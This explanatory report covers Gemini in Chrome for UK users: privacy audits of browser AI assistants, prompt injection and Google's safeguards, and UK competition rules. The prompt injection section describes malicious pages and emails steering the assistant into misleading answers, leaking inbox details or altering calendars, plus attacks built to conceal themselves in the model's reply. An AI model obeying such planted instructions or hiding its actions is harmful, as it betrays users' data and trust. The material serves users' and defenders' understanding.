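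The ICO is also concerned about personal assistants that combine data from many services. An assistant with access to someone's email, calendar and accounts can build a detailed picture of that person and of the people they deal with. The ICO uses the term "invisible processing" for when an organisation uses people's information without their knowledge, as happened to the father in the example above.

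Neither that chapter nor the report's summary mentions Gemini in Chrome. The UK version is less autonomous than many of the systems the ICO has in mind, since it can't operate websites. But it can change a calendar and search an inbox, so some of the same concerns apply. The ICO said that design choices, such as which data a system can access, affect how the law applies. It planned workshops with industry and a consultation on automated decisions.

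### What independent audits have found

Nobody appears to have independently audited the data that Gemini in Chrome sends to Google. Researchers have tested similar products, and their results show what such an audit could check.

The closest study is *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten popular AI assistants that people add to Chrome as extensions, including Sider, Monica and Perplexity. The team installed each one on a laptop and used software to decrypt and record everything the browser sent. They then visited 20 websites, half public, such as news sites, and half private, such as email and a university health portal. On each site they asked the assistant to summarise the page and answer a follow-up question, for a total of 200 tests.

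Several assistants sent whole pages, including medical records and students' grades, to their makers' servers. One, Harpa, collected the full page on all 20 sites, although its entry in Google's extension store said it didn't collect user data. Only Merlin collected what the researchers had typed into forms, including a social security number on an American tax site. Merlin also sent users' questions to Google Analytics, a service that measures website use.

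More reassuringly, none of the ten assistants tracked ordinary scrolling and clicking when the researchers weren't using its features. Wiseone asked for permission on each new website. Perplexity sent only the page's address and had its own server fetch the page, so it couldn't read anything behind a login. With either design, an assistant can be useful on public pages without automatically receiving private ones. Gemini's default is less protective because it shares the current tab in each new chat, even if the page is private.

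The researchers also tested whether the assistants built profiles of their users. They invented a man and revealed his location, age, gender, wealth and interest in horses. When they revealed these facts through searches, four assistants later gave answers that matched all five. Some of these answers may have been guesses, because Sider and Monica also gave the expected answers about age and interests in a comparison test where the researchers had revealed nothing.

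Vekaria and colleagues published the study in March 2025, two months before Google released the first version of Gemini in Chrome. Extension developers can also make very different choices from Google's, so the results can't show what Chrome sends.

In a second audit, *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) examined eight tools that operate websites for the user, including a Google product. They took 15 measurements, such as whether a tool switched off the browser's privacy protections or gave personal details to a site. They counted only problems that a person using the underlying browser directly wouldn't have had, and found 30 vulnerabilities, at least one in every tool.

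The Google product was Project Mariner, an experimental agent that ran in a browser on Google's servers. It did well in one respect, which was asking the user how to respond to a cookie notice. The study deliberately excluded assistants that only chat about pages, so it is more relevant to auto browse in the US than to the UK version of Gemini in Chrome.

*FORGETMENOT* (2026), a newer test of Gemini's memory, checked whether Gemini's emails to other people included personal details it remembered only from earlier chats. Gemini revealed 59 details, or 71% of those tested, at least once, including a home address, a miscarriage and heavy drinking. The overall leakage rate was lower, at 31.9%, and Gemini rarely revealed identifiers.

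This was a small demonstration and didn't use the Chrome panel, but it still matters to UK users because they have both memory and email drafting. Reading a draft before sending it gives users a chance to remove details that shouldn't be there, but turning off memory is safer for someone who has discussed their health with Gemini and also uses it to write to colleagues.

Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* describes a study that tested whether seven AI browsers and assistants, including Chrome with Gemini, keep information from different websites apart. This separation affects whether a malicious page could steal data, but the study doesn't show what Google collects.

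An audit of Gemini in Chrome could reuse much of Vekaria's method. Researchers could put invented details in a page's visible text, in a closed section and in an unfinished form, then record which ones Chrome sends. They could repeat the test after removing the tab and after turning off default sharing, to check whether those controls work. They couldn't test what happens on Google's servers this way, such as how long "temporarily" lasts or which chats reviewers read. For that, users have to rely on Google's statements or a regulator's investigation.

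## Can a malicious web page mislead the assistant?

Yes, a web page can contain instructions written for Gemini, and Gemini may follow them instead of doing what the user asked. This is called prompt injection. For most UK users, the most likely harm is a misleading answer. The risk is greater for those who have connected Gmail and Calendar, and greatest with auto browse, which UK users don't have. Google has several safeguards but doesn't promise they will stop every attack.

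### Why Gemini can confuse a page with its user

The model bases its answer on everything in its context, including the user's request and the page's text. Google uses techniques to make the model prioritize the user's words, but a sentence on the page that reads like a request can still affect the answer much as a real request would.

Older software can separate commands and data more strictly. In an attack called SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a website's form runs as a command in the site's database. Developers can prevent this by specifying in advance which part is the command and which is data, so the database never runs the data.

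Language models don't separate instructions from data, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In one of the article's examples, a job applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. The recruiter wants the system to assess the CV, but the model may treat the hidden text as an instruction.

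Malicious instructions can appear on a website the attacker doesn't own. Nathan Parker of Chrome's security team warns that they can be in user reviews and in content from other companies embedded in a page (Parker (2025), *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). Staying on well-known sites therefore lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

### One hotel page, three levels of access

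Suppose a user is comparing three hotels, and one hotel's page contains instructions meant to mislead AI assistants.

If Gemini can only read the shared tabs, a malicious hotel page might still lead it to recommend that hotel, leave out its breakfast charge or misreport a rival's price. Someone would have caused the error for their own benefit, but it could look like an ordinary mistake. This risk applies to everyone in the UK who uses the assistant.

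If a UK user has connected Google Workspace, Gemini can also search their email and change their calendar. A malicious instruction might lead it to copy private details into a draft email, or to move or delete an event. The user can read a draft before sending it, but Calendar may save a change before they check it. Emails can also contain malicious instructions, and anyone who knows the user's address can send one.

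Auto browse carries risks that don't apply in the UK. Gemini might book a room the user never agreed to, or pass information from one signed-in site to another. Google's help page gives more serious examples, such as an agent posting private information from emails or documents to a public website, or sending the user's Gmail messages to an outside service without their knowledge.

### How common malicious instructions are

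In 2026, Google researchers searched an archive of public web pages for injected instructions. Many of their first matches were harmless, such as research papers and security articles about prompt injection. After filtering these out, the researchers found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, text meant to influence search rankings and some malicious attacks, according to SecurityWeek. They left social media for a separate study.

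In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team from the AI company Perplexity and two American universities, studied about 1.09 million pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Automated checks had flagged most of these pages as possibly malicious. Three AI models then classified 58,036 of them (5.3%) as containing a real attempt to redirect an agent. The share across the whole web would be much lower, since the sample was mostly suspicious pages.

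These studies show that malicious instructions exist on real websites, but not how likely a UK user is to come across one.

### What Google's safeguards are meant to prevent

The table shows the main safeguards that Google describes.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Does it apply in the UK? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known threats | Gemini following instructions in a page or email | Yes |
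| Blocking or leaving out suspicious content | Malicious text influencing an answer | Yes, according to Google's general Gemini help page |
| Confirmation before sensitive actions | Gemini doing something the user didn't ask for | Yes, but Google hasn't listed the actions |
| Handing steps back to the user | Unwanted payments, agreements or accounts | No, auto browse only |
| Limits on sites and actions | Gemini reaching data on unrelated sites or doing things unrelated to the task | No, auto browse only |

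Google uses an automated system to write malicious instructions designed to obtain sensitive information, then trains Gemini on examples of ignoring them and carrying out the user's original request (Google DeepMind, 2025). DeepMind reported that this lowered the success rate of attacks without making Gemini much worse at normal tasks.

If Gemini detects something suspicious, it may show a warning and ignore some or all of the content, according to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*. For example, it may refuse to summarise a group of emails if one of them is malicious. Google also removes suspicious web addresses from Gemini's answers, according to its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Removing them could protect someone who only wants a summary, which a confirmation step couldn't do because a summary involves no action to confirm.

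Auto browse has more layers of defense because it can do more damage. Parker calls the model that reads pages and plans the next step "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection, so Google has a second model check whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. The second model receives a description of the action but not the page's text, so the page can't mislead it directly. A similar check determines which websites are relevant to the task.

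Some protections don't depend on a model's judgement. For example, Chrome uses a fixed list of sensitive sites to decide when auto browse must ask for confirmation before opening a site.

Google tells auto browse users that its safeguards "do not guarantee protection against all risks". Parker also acknowledges that the software that scans pages for malicious instructions can't catch everything. In a post about Gemini in Gmail and other Workspace services, Gavish (2026), of Google's AI security team, wrote that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

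Chrome's Gemini panel also had a security flaw, which the security company Palo Alto Networks found and Google fixed in January 2026, according to SecurityWeek.

### How often attacks succeed against Gemini models

No published test appears to measure how often attacks on Gemini in Chrome succeed. Researchers have tested Gemini models in other systems, without Chrome's full set of safeguards, and their results vary widely.

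Chen and colleagues gave AI agents 1,024 tasks in a closed test environment. They first used malicious instructions from their collection unchanged. If an attack failed, software revised it using the agent's response and tried again, up to 64 attempts in total.

Two other tests measured how often agents followed malicious instructions in outside content. *LivePI* (2026) covered several kinds of content, including email, and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) included browser tasks.

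*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition, supported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 464 participants tried to make 13 models take harmful actions. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model's final reply also hid what had happened. The researchers later reran 2,679 successful attacks on those models and on two others, including Gemini 3 Pro.

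| Test | Gemini model | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 3.1 Pro | Original attacks | 2.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 3.1 Pro | Up to 64 attempts | 92.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 3.5 Flash-Lite | Original attacks | 4.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | 3.5 Flash-Lite | Up to 64 attempts | 93.6% |
| *LivePI* | 3.1 Pro | Several kinds of content | 29.6% |
| *DTap* | 3 Pro | Browser tasks | 62.2% |
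| Dziemian and colleagues | 2.5 Pro | All competition attempts | 8.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 2.5 Pro | Reused successful attacks | 45% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 3 Pro | Reused successful attacks | 16% |

Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the original attacks succeeded on 30 of the 1,024 tasks. Revising the attacks raised the total to 951, or 93%. That is the success rate for an attacker who could keep trying and see why each attempt failed, so it doesn't mean that 93% of malicious pages would fool Gemini.

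Gemini also did worse than some rivals under these conditions. Repeated attacks succeeded on 65% of tasks against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 31% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

UK users are most exposed to attacks that only change the assistant's answer, and these were also the easiest to carry out. Repeated attempts against Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 84% for attacks that had to change something else, such as a file or message.

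In *LivePI*, attacks delivered by email succeeded less often than those delivered by most other routes, with success rates between 2% and 20% across the five models tested. This is mildly reassuring for people who use Gemini to search their inbox, although even 2% could matter to someone who receives many malicious emails.

The competition favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would rarely have this information. But the requirement to hide the attack was realistic, so users can't rely on Gemini's reply to reveal that something has gone wrong.

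The drop from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro suggests that Google's models are getting harder to mislead. The side panel probably runs on an even newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports a "significant leap" in resistance to prompt injection, as measured by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, but gives no figure. Google's model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't list one among its safety results either.

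### Why recognising an attack isn't enough

A model may follow a malicious instruction even if it can recognise the attack. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to carry out tasks on malicious pages and, separately, to judge whether the same pages contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the malicious instruction, it correctly identified the attack when asked to judge the page.

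An assistant that blocked every suspicious-looking page would also fail on many harmless ones. When the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a detector, it wrongly flagged between 17.5% and 22.7% of harmless pages, depending on the format. Many pages contain legitimate instructions, such as "click here to continue", which are hard to tell apart from malicious ones.

Google uses specialised detectors, which may do better. The researchers' own small detector had a false alarm rate of 1.4% to 7.4% on the same pages.

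### What the National Cyber Security Centre advises

In the NCSC's article, David C argues that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable", so someone without access to a user's account may be able to trick the model into using its own access for them. Developers can make attacks less likely and less harmful, but some risk will remain. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for tasks where that risk is too high.

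The article advises security professionals to set fixed rules, independent of the model, that limit what an AI system can do, and to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Auto browse's list of sensitive sites is one such rule. Organisations should also keep records that would reveal failed attacks, since an attacker will probably need several attempts.

David C also recommends a simple principle, which is that a model reading someone's material should have no more access than that person would. By this standard, an assistant that is reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to change the user's calendar. Connecting Workspace gives Gemini access to both, so UK users have to create some of this separation themselves:

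- They can leave Workspace disconnected if they only want help with web pages.
- If they do connect it, they can start a new chat for an unfamiliar website and avoid asking about emails or events there. Google tells auto browse users to be especially watchful when they use connected apps in the same chat.
- Before sharing an unfamiliar page, they can remove any tabs that contain private information.
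- If an answer unexpectedly tells them to follow a link, phone a number or enter a password, they should find the organisation's contact details independently.
- If Gemini mentions an action they didn't request, they should check their calendar and email drafts, because its reply may not mention everything it did.

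## Do UK competition rules cover it, and how does it affect rivals and publishers?

UK competition rules mostly don't cover Gemini in Chrome. The CMA has special powers over Google's search business, and these extend to AI Mode but not to the Gemini assistant. The CMA has also proposed that Chrome offer users a choice of default search service, including rival AI assistants, but the proposal doesn't appear to affect the "Ask Gemini" button. Publishers have good evidence that AI summaries in Google's search results reduce visits to their sites, but nobody appears to have measured what they lose when Gemini summarises a page the reader has already opened.

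### What the CMA decided in October 2025

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA give a firm "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The firm must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can then set binding rules for the firm, called conduct requirements, after a public consultation. The status itself creates no immediate duties and doesn't mean the firm has done anything wrong.

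The CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search and search advertising on 10 October 2025. More than 90% of UK searches take place on Google, according to the CMA (2025). The designation lasts until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA ends or extends it.

The status applies to an activity, not the whole company, so the CMA had to decide which Google products count as general search. It defined general search as a service that searches the web, and sometimes other sources, to return information on any subject. The annex to the CMA's *SMS Decision Notice* includes Google Search "however it is accessed", along with AI Mode and AI Overviews (the AI summaries in ordinary search results). It lists the "Gemini AI assistant" as outside the designation.

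Google agreed that AI Mode was part of Search, and nobody who responded to the CMA's consultations asked for it to be left out.

### Why the CMA left Gemini out

When the CMA opened its investigation, it proposed to cover Gemini whenever the assistant used Google's search technology. It dropped that proposal after looking at how Gemini works and what people use it for, as it explained in *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025).

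Gemini sometimes looks things up with Google Search before it answers, a process called grounding. It sends Search a query and adds the results to the model's context. Google told the CMA that this happened for a minority of prompts. The CMA concluded that in these cases Gemini was a "user" of Google Search. The designation covers the results that Search supplies, but not the answer Gemini writes from them.

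The CMA also found that people still used AI assistants much less than search engines. Queries to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI and Gemini together equalled 5% to 10% of the number of Google searches, and queries to Gemini alone equalled less than 1%. In a consumer survey, 5% to 9% of people used AI assistants "frequently" or "most often" to find a product, a simple fact or a particular website. The CMA called the evidence mixed because some people did use assistants much like a search engine.

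These figures are now more than a year old. The CMA took its examples of Gemini's answers from the app and website in June 2025, 13 months before the browser panel reached the UK. Google had argued that Gemini was distinct from Search partly because people opened it through "dedicated interfaces", such as that app and website. In Chrome, the Gemini button and the address bar share a window, which makes this separation less clear.

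The CMA's product list doesn't name Gemini in Chrome. The panel seems to be another way to open the Gemini assistant, which is outside the designation, so the panel is probably outside it too. But Google must keep assessing which of its products, including new ones, fit the definition of general search.

The reasons for leaving Gemini out arguably fit the panel better than the website, because someone who asks for a summary of an open page isn't searching the web. The case for leaving it out is weaker when the user asks the panel to find something the page doesn't contain.

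### Who objected

Several publishers and trade bodies, including Guardian Media Group, DMG Media (which owns the Daily Mail), the News Media Association and the European Publishers Council, wanted the CMA to include Gemini. Objectors argued that Gemini uses Google Search to answer questions and returns structured results, so it should face the same rules as Search. Publishers have an interest in this because any protection they win in search might not apply when a reader asks Gemini instead.

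In *KGI Comments on SMS Investigation into Google’s General Search Services* (2025), the Knight Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University in the US, also raised concerns about treating Gemini as an ordinary user of Google Search. It told the CMA that Google could easily change several of the features that supposedly set Gemini apart. This is a reasonable worry, because Google decides how to brand Gemini, where to put it and how to charge for it.

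The consumer group Which? supported leaving Gemini out. The CMA found that neither side had offered new evidence or arguments in the final consultation.

Google agreed with Gemini's exclusion but not with the CMA's plan to keep it under review, which Google (2025) said was based on "unknown and unknowable criteria". It wanted the CMA to reopen the question only if the main facts changed, for example if Gemini shared its branding, access and revenue model with Search and became the leading AI assistant. The CMA refused this limit and may consider how many people use Gemini to search, how their uses change and how closely the assistant depends on Google Search. It has promised a public consultation before adding Gemini to the list.

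Even then, the CMA could add only Gemini's search uses. Designating Google for AI assistants in general would require a separate investigation.

### Two Google products in one browser

Suppose a user viewing a hotel's page wants to find a cheaper one nearby with parking. The designation covers AI Mode, which they can use from the address bar, but not the side panel that opens when they click "Ask Gemini". They might get similar answers from both, and nothing on the screen would show that different rules applied.

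Desktop Chrome isn't on the list of designated products either. The CMA treated the browser, like Google's smart speakers, as an "access point" to Google Search, and decided that being an access point wasn't enough to bring a product within the designation.

The CMA could still act on Gemini, because the Act also lets it set rules to stop a firm using its power in a designated activity to gain an advantage elsewhere, or using other products to strengthen that power. Google argued that such rules shouldn't apply to Gemini, but the CMA disagreed. It gave examples involving Google News, a separate product that is also outside the designation. The CMA could act if Google favoured Google News in search results or tied it to search. It could presumably also act if Google's search results favoured Gemini over ChatGPT.

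The button in Chrome is a harder case because Google can put it there by virtue of owning the browser, so the CMA would have to show a connection with Google's power in search. It could start from its findings that Chrome gives Google access to data that competitors may not have and influence over how people reach search services, and that many of the barriers protecting Google Search also affect AI assistants that could compete with it. But none of the conduct requirements the CMA has imposed so far appears to target the button.

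### Whether the mobile designation reaches desktop Chrome

The CMA gave Google a second designation on 22 October 2025. According to the CMA's *Google's mobile platform* page, it covers Google's mobile operating systems, app distribution, and mobile browser and browser engine. It doesn't cover desktop Chrome.

Google launched Gemini in Chrome in the UK on desktop computers only, so the mobile designation did not directly affect the July release. It could matter if Google brings the assistant to Chrome on Android phones in the UK. The measures the CMA has pursued with Google under this designation in 2026 concern app stores, including how Google reviews and ranks apps.

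### The proposed choice screen

The CMA wants to make it easier for people to use a search service other than Google. Its first proposal, published in *Consultation* (2026) on 28 January, covered a choice screen and the ways people can change their default later. That draft would also have stopped Chrome from asking people who had switched whether they wanted to change back to Google.

On 23 September, the CMA (2026) published a stronger version. Google would have to show people a choice of search services when they first open Chrome or use an Android phone, then prompt them every year to choose a default. AI assistants could appear on this choice screen if they met certain criteria, including technical and security requirements. Every service on the screen would have to credit publishers fairly and make the original content easy to reach.

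In *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, Rijo (2026) reports that the search choice screen would have 12 places and that Chrome users on desktop computers and iPhones couldn't skip it. Rijo also describes a "test-drive" of at least a week, which would presumably give people time to try a service before settling on it.

The CMA told interested parties at a roundtable that between 15 million and 35 million more users would get a choice screen through Chrome on desktop computers and iPhones or iPads, according to its *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary*.

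Wraight (2026) reported in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* that the CMA hadn't made a final decision by early November. No decision has surfaced since, although the CMA expected to make one by the end of 2026.

### Whether it would change the Ask Gemini button

The CMA's proposal concerns the default search service, and the Ask Gemini button isn't one. In its September announcement, the CMA refers throughout to people choosing a "search service" or "default provider". It doesn't mention the button or the side panel, or propose that Google offer a choice of assistant there.

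If the rule took effect and a user chose ChatGPT, Chrome would send their address-bar searches to ChatGPT, but the Ask Gemini button would still open Gemini.

A default search service normally receives what the user types in the address bar, while Gemini also receives the content of the shared tab. A user with a hotel's page open could therefore ask Gemini "Is breakfast included?" without naming the hotel. If ChatGPT were the default search service, it would receive only those three words and couldn't identify the hotel. The CMA's announcement doesn't mention giving the chosen service access to open tabs.

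The proposal could still weaken Gemini's position indirectly, because someone used to asking ChatGPT from the address bar might have less reason to open the Gemini panel. But the proposal wouldn't give rivals equal access to the feature that distinguishes a browser assistant from an ordinary chatbot.

### What Google and its rivals think of the plan

EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) reports that Google opposes including AI assistants on search choice screens. Google had already criticised the CMA's wider package of search rules in February. Its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) supported the law's general aims but argued that some of the draft rules would have "disproportionate and detrimental consequences". It warned of harm to users, publishers and businesses, and to Google's ability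 to invest in the UK.

OpenAI wants broader eligibility. In March, it told the CMA that ChatGPT worked much like AI Overviews and AI Mode, which the regulator already treats as search (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also asked for simpler entry criteria, arguing that each extra condition would make it harder for rivals to take part.

During the designation investigation, Google had described Gemini very differently, as mainly a tool for generating content rather than finding information. Each company's argument suits its own interests, since Google benefits if the law treats assistants as something other than search, and OpenAI benefits if ChatGPT can compete for the address bar.

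The CMA's position may look inconsistent, since it left Gemini out of general search but would let people choose ChatGPT as a search service. The CMA anticipated this in its 2025 decision, saying that its finding applied only to Gemini and left open whether other assistants provide general search. That distinction is legally consistent, but it will be harder to defend if people come to use Gemini and ChatGPT in the same way.

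DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that promotes itself on privacy, told the CMA that the proposed method of allocating places could favour large AI apps. With only 12 places, each one given to a popular chatbot would leave one fewer for small search engines.

### Whether choice screens work

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to show choice screens for both Search and Chrome. These screens reduced the two products' market shares by less than 2%, according to research cited in the Knight Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026). The institute concluded that choice screens alone had failed to change market conditions in Europe.

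A similar fall in the UK would still leave Google with about 88% of searches, but it could matter to a small competitor. If 2% of the 15 to 35 million people who would see the new screen switched, Google's rivals would gain 300,000 to 700,000 users.

The UK version could work better because it would include AI assistants and prompt people every year. Some people who have never wanted another search engine might choose ChatGPT, which they already use. The test-drive could also help, since people used to Google have little reason to pick an unfamiliar service from a list. But the European results don't show whether any of these changes would make a large difference.

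### What rivals offer in browsers

Chrome accounts for roughly 60% of web browsing on UK desktop computers, going by recent estimates from StatCounter, which counts visits to a large sample of websites. That is well below Google's share of search, and people who use other browsers have plenty of AI assistants to choose from. By the end of 2025, these included:

- **Microsoft Edge**, which comes with Windows and includes Copilot. It can answer questions about a page and, with permission, compare open tabs.
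- **Brave**, which has a built-in assistant called Leo that can summarise pages.
- **Firefox**, which lets people open a chatbot in its sidebar and choose between several companies' products.
- **Comet**, a free browser built around Perplexity's assistant.

Browser makers change these features often, so the details may have moved on.

Like Google, Microsoft promotes its assistant, Copilot, through its own browser. Microsoft has an advantage because that browser, Edge, is already on every new Windows computer. Firefox is the closest example of what a choice of assistant in Chrome might look like.

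Rivals such as Perplexity can reach people inside Chrome through extensions, but users have to find the extension, install it and approve its permissions. Gemini also requires an opt-in, but its button is already in the toolbar.

OpenAI tried the harder route of persuading people to change browsers, but decided to close its Atlas browser about nine months after releasing it. This fits the view that even a company with a very popular chatbot struggles to draw people away from Chrome. But OpenAI may have had other reasons, and Atlas was available only on Macs, so it could never have reached most desktop users.

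Closing Atlas also makes the choice screen more valuable to OpenAI, because without its own browser the company depends more on people opening its app or choosing ChatGPT in another company's browser.

### What publishers gained in June 2026

On 3 June, the CMA imposed its first conduct requirement on Google, to give publishers more control over how it uses their work in AI. (It added requirements on fair ranking and data portability two weeks later.) The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) sets out five duties. Google must:

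- give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI
- explain clearly how it uses that content
- give them detailed figures on how people engage with their content in Search's AI features
- take reasonable steps to credit content clearly and accurately in general search, with a clear way for people to reach it
- explain its approach to crediting sources.

The duty to provide the controls took effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the CMA imposed it, according to PPC Land (2026). Stronach reported in *Study* that Google planned to test the controls in the UK before releasing them worldwide. Stronach also quoted Tim Cowen of the Movement for an Open Web, which campaigns against the power of large technology platforms. Cowen called the rules a first step and complained that they gave publishers no way to earn money from AI use of their work.

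The CMA's summary of the requirement doesn't mention Gemini in Chrome. The table shows how the rules appear to apply to the two Google products in the browser.

| | AI Mode | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Within the search designation | Yes | No, but the CMA may review this |
| Google must give publishers figures on engagement | Yes | No |
| Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources | Yes | No |
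| Publishers can control use of their search content | Yes | Possibly, if Gemini uses content from Google Search |
| Publishers can stop a reader sharing an open page | Not applicable | Apparently not |

The fourth row is uncertain because the CMA worded the first duty broadly. It refers to "generative AI" in general, while the duty on engagement figures is limited to AI features in Search. The controls might therefore restrict what Gemini can take from Google's search index.

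The new controls are much less likely to affect a page the reader has open, because Gemini gets the text from the reader's browser and doesn't need Google's index. A newspaper could use the controls to keep an article out of AI Overviews, but a subscriber could still open the article and ask Gemini to summarise it.

### The experiment with 1,065 Chrome users

The best evidence on how AI summaries affect publishers comes from an experiment on Google Search in the US. Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University recruited desktop Chrome users, and 1,065 took part in January and February 2026. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, their draft paper from April 2026, describes the method.

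Each participant installed a Chrome extension that recorded their browsing for up to two weeks. The extension assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- 396 people saw Google Search as usual, including any AI Overviews.
- 374 people saw the same search pages without AI Overviews. The extension removed each summary and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

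The main comparison is between the first two groups, which total 770 people. When a search triggered an AI Overview, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary links to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension had hidden it. By the April draft's figures, the summaries therefore cut these "organic" clicks by about 38%. The revised paper, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), puts the fall at 39.8% in its abstract. It also found that searches with no such clicks rose by 34.5%.

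There are good reasons to trust the result. Google decides which searches get a summary, so a difference in clicks between searches with and without one could reflect what people were looking for. Random assignment avoids this problem. The two groups clicked at almost the same rate on searches that wouldn't have triggered a summary. More than 95% of participants in each group either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure.

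The 39.8% figure applies only to searches where a summary appeared, about 42% of the total. Based on the click rates in the April draft, the fall across all searches is about 16%. This is still a serious loss for a website that depends on Google, and it would grow if Google showed summaries more often.

Removing the summaries didn't make people less satisfied with their searches or make information seem harder to find. It also didn't change how long people stayed on the websites they visited, which Agarwal and Sen contrast with Google's claim that AI Overviews send publishers higher-quality visits. Links inside the summaries produced only about 8% of all clicks. The researchers therefore doubt that letting publishers opt out will bring back much traffic on its own, since people may still read a summary written from other sources without clicking anything.

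People in the AI Mode group visited publishers' sites even less, but many uninstalled the extension or found a way around it. Those who stayed may have liked AI more than most people, so this result is only suggestive.

An observational study is consistent with this. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 people for a month and found that they clicked on a result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The study couldn't show that the summaries caused the difference.

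### Why the side panel may be different

An AI Overview can stop someone from visiting a website. When Gemini summarises an open page, the visit has already happened.

In the experiment, 1,000 searches that triggered a summary would have led to about 380 clicks on outside websites, compared with 610 without one, so publishers would have lost about 230 clicks. If the people who still clicked through then asked Gemini about the pages they had opened, the websites would already have received those visits. Applying the 39.8% figure to the panel would therefore count a loss that had not occurred.

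The panel could still harm publishers after the page has loaded. Someone who gets the main points of a long article from Gemini may not scroll past the first few paragraphs, and would then miss the adverts and links to other stories further down. They may also be less likely to remember which newspaper they were reading, or to subscribe to it. Agarwal and Sen's finding about time spent on websites doesn't show whether this happens, because the researchers didn't compare behaviour with and without Gemini in Chrome. Some of their participants could have used it, as it was already available in the US.

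Some websites might gain visits. A shopper who knows that Gemini can compare ten tabs may open ten shops' pages instead of three. A small shop that depends on sales rather than adverts could benefit more from being one of the ten than from having the shopper read its whole page.

The experiment is most relevant when someone asks the panel a question that the open page can't answer. Suppose a reader is reading an article about a new train line and asks Gemini how ticket prices have changed over the past decade. If Gemini finds the answer with Google Search and shows it in the panel, the reader may never visit the websites it came from. Something similar happens with AI Overviews, though the size of the effect could differ.

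Publishers may find it hard to tell how often this happens. Their records will show that someone opened the article, but probably not that the person asked Gemini to summarise it. The June requirement doesn't oblige Google to tell them.
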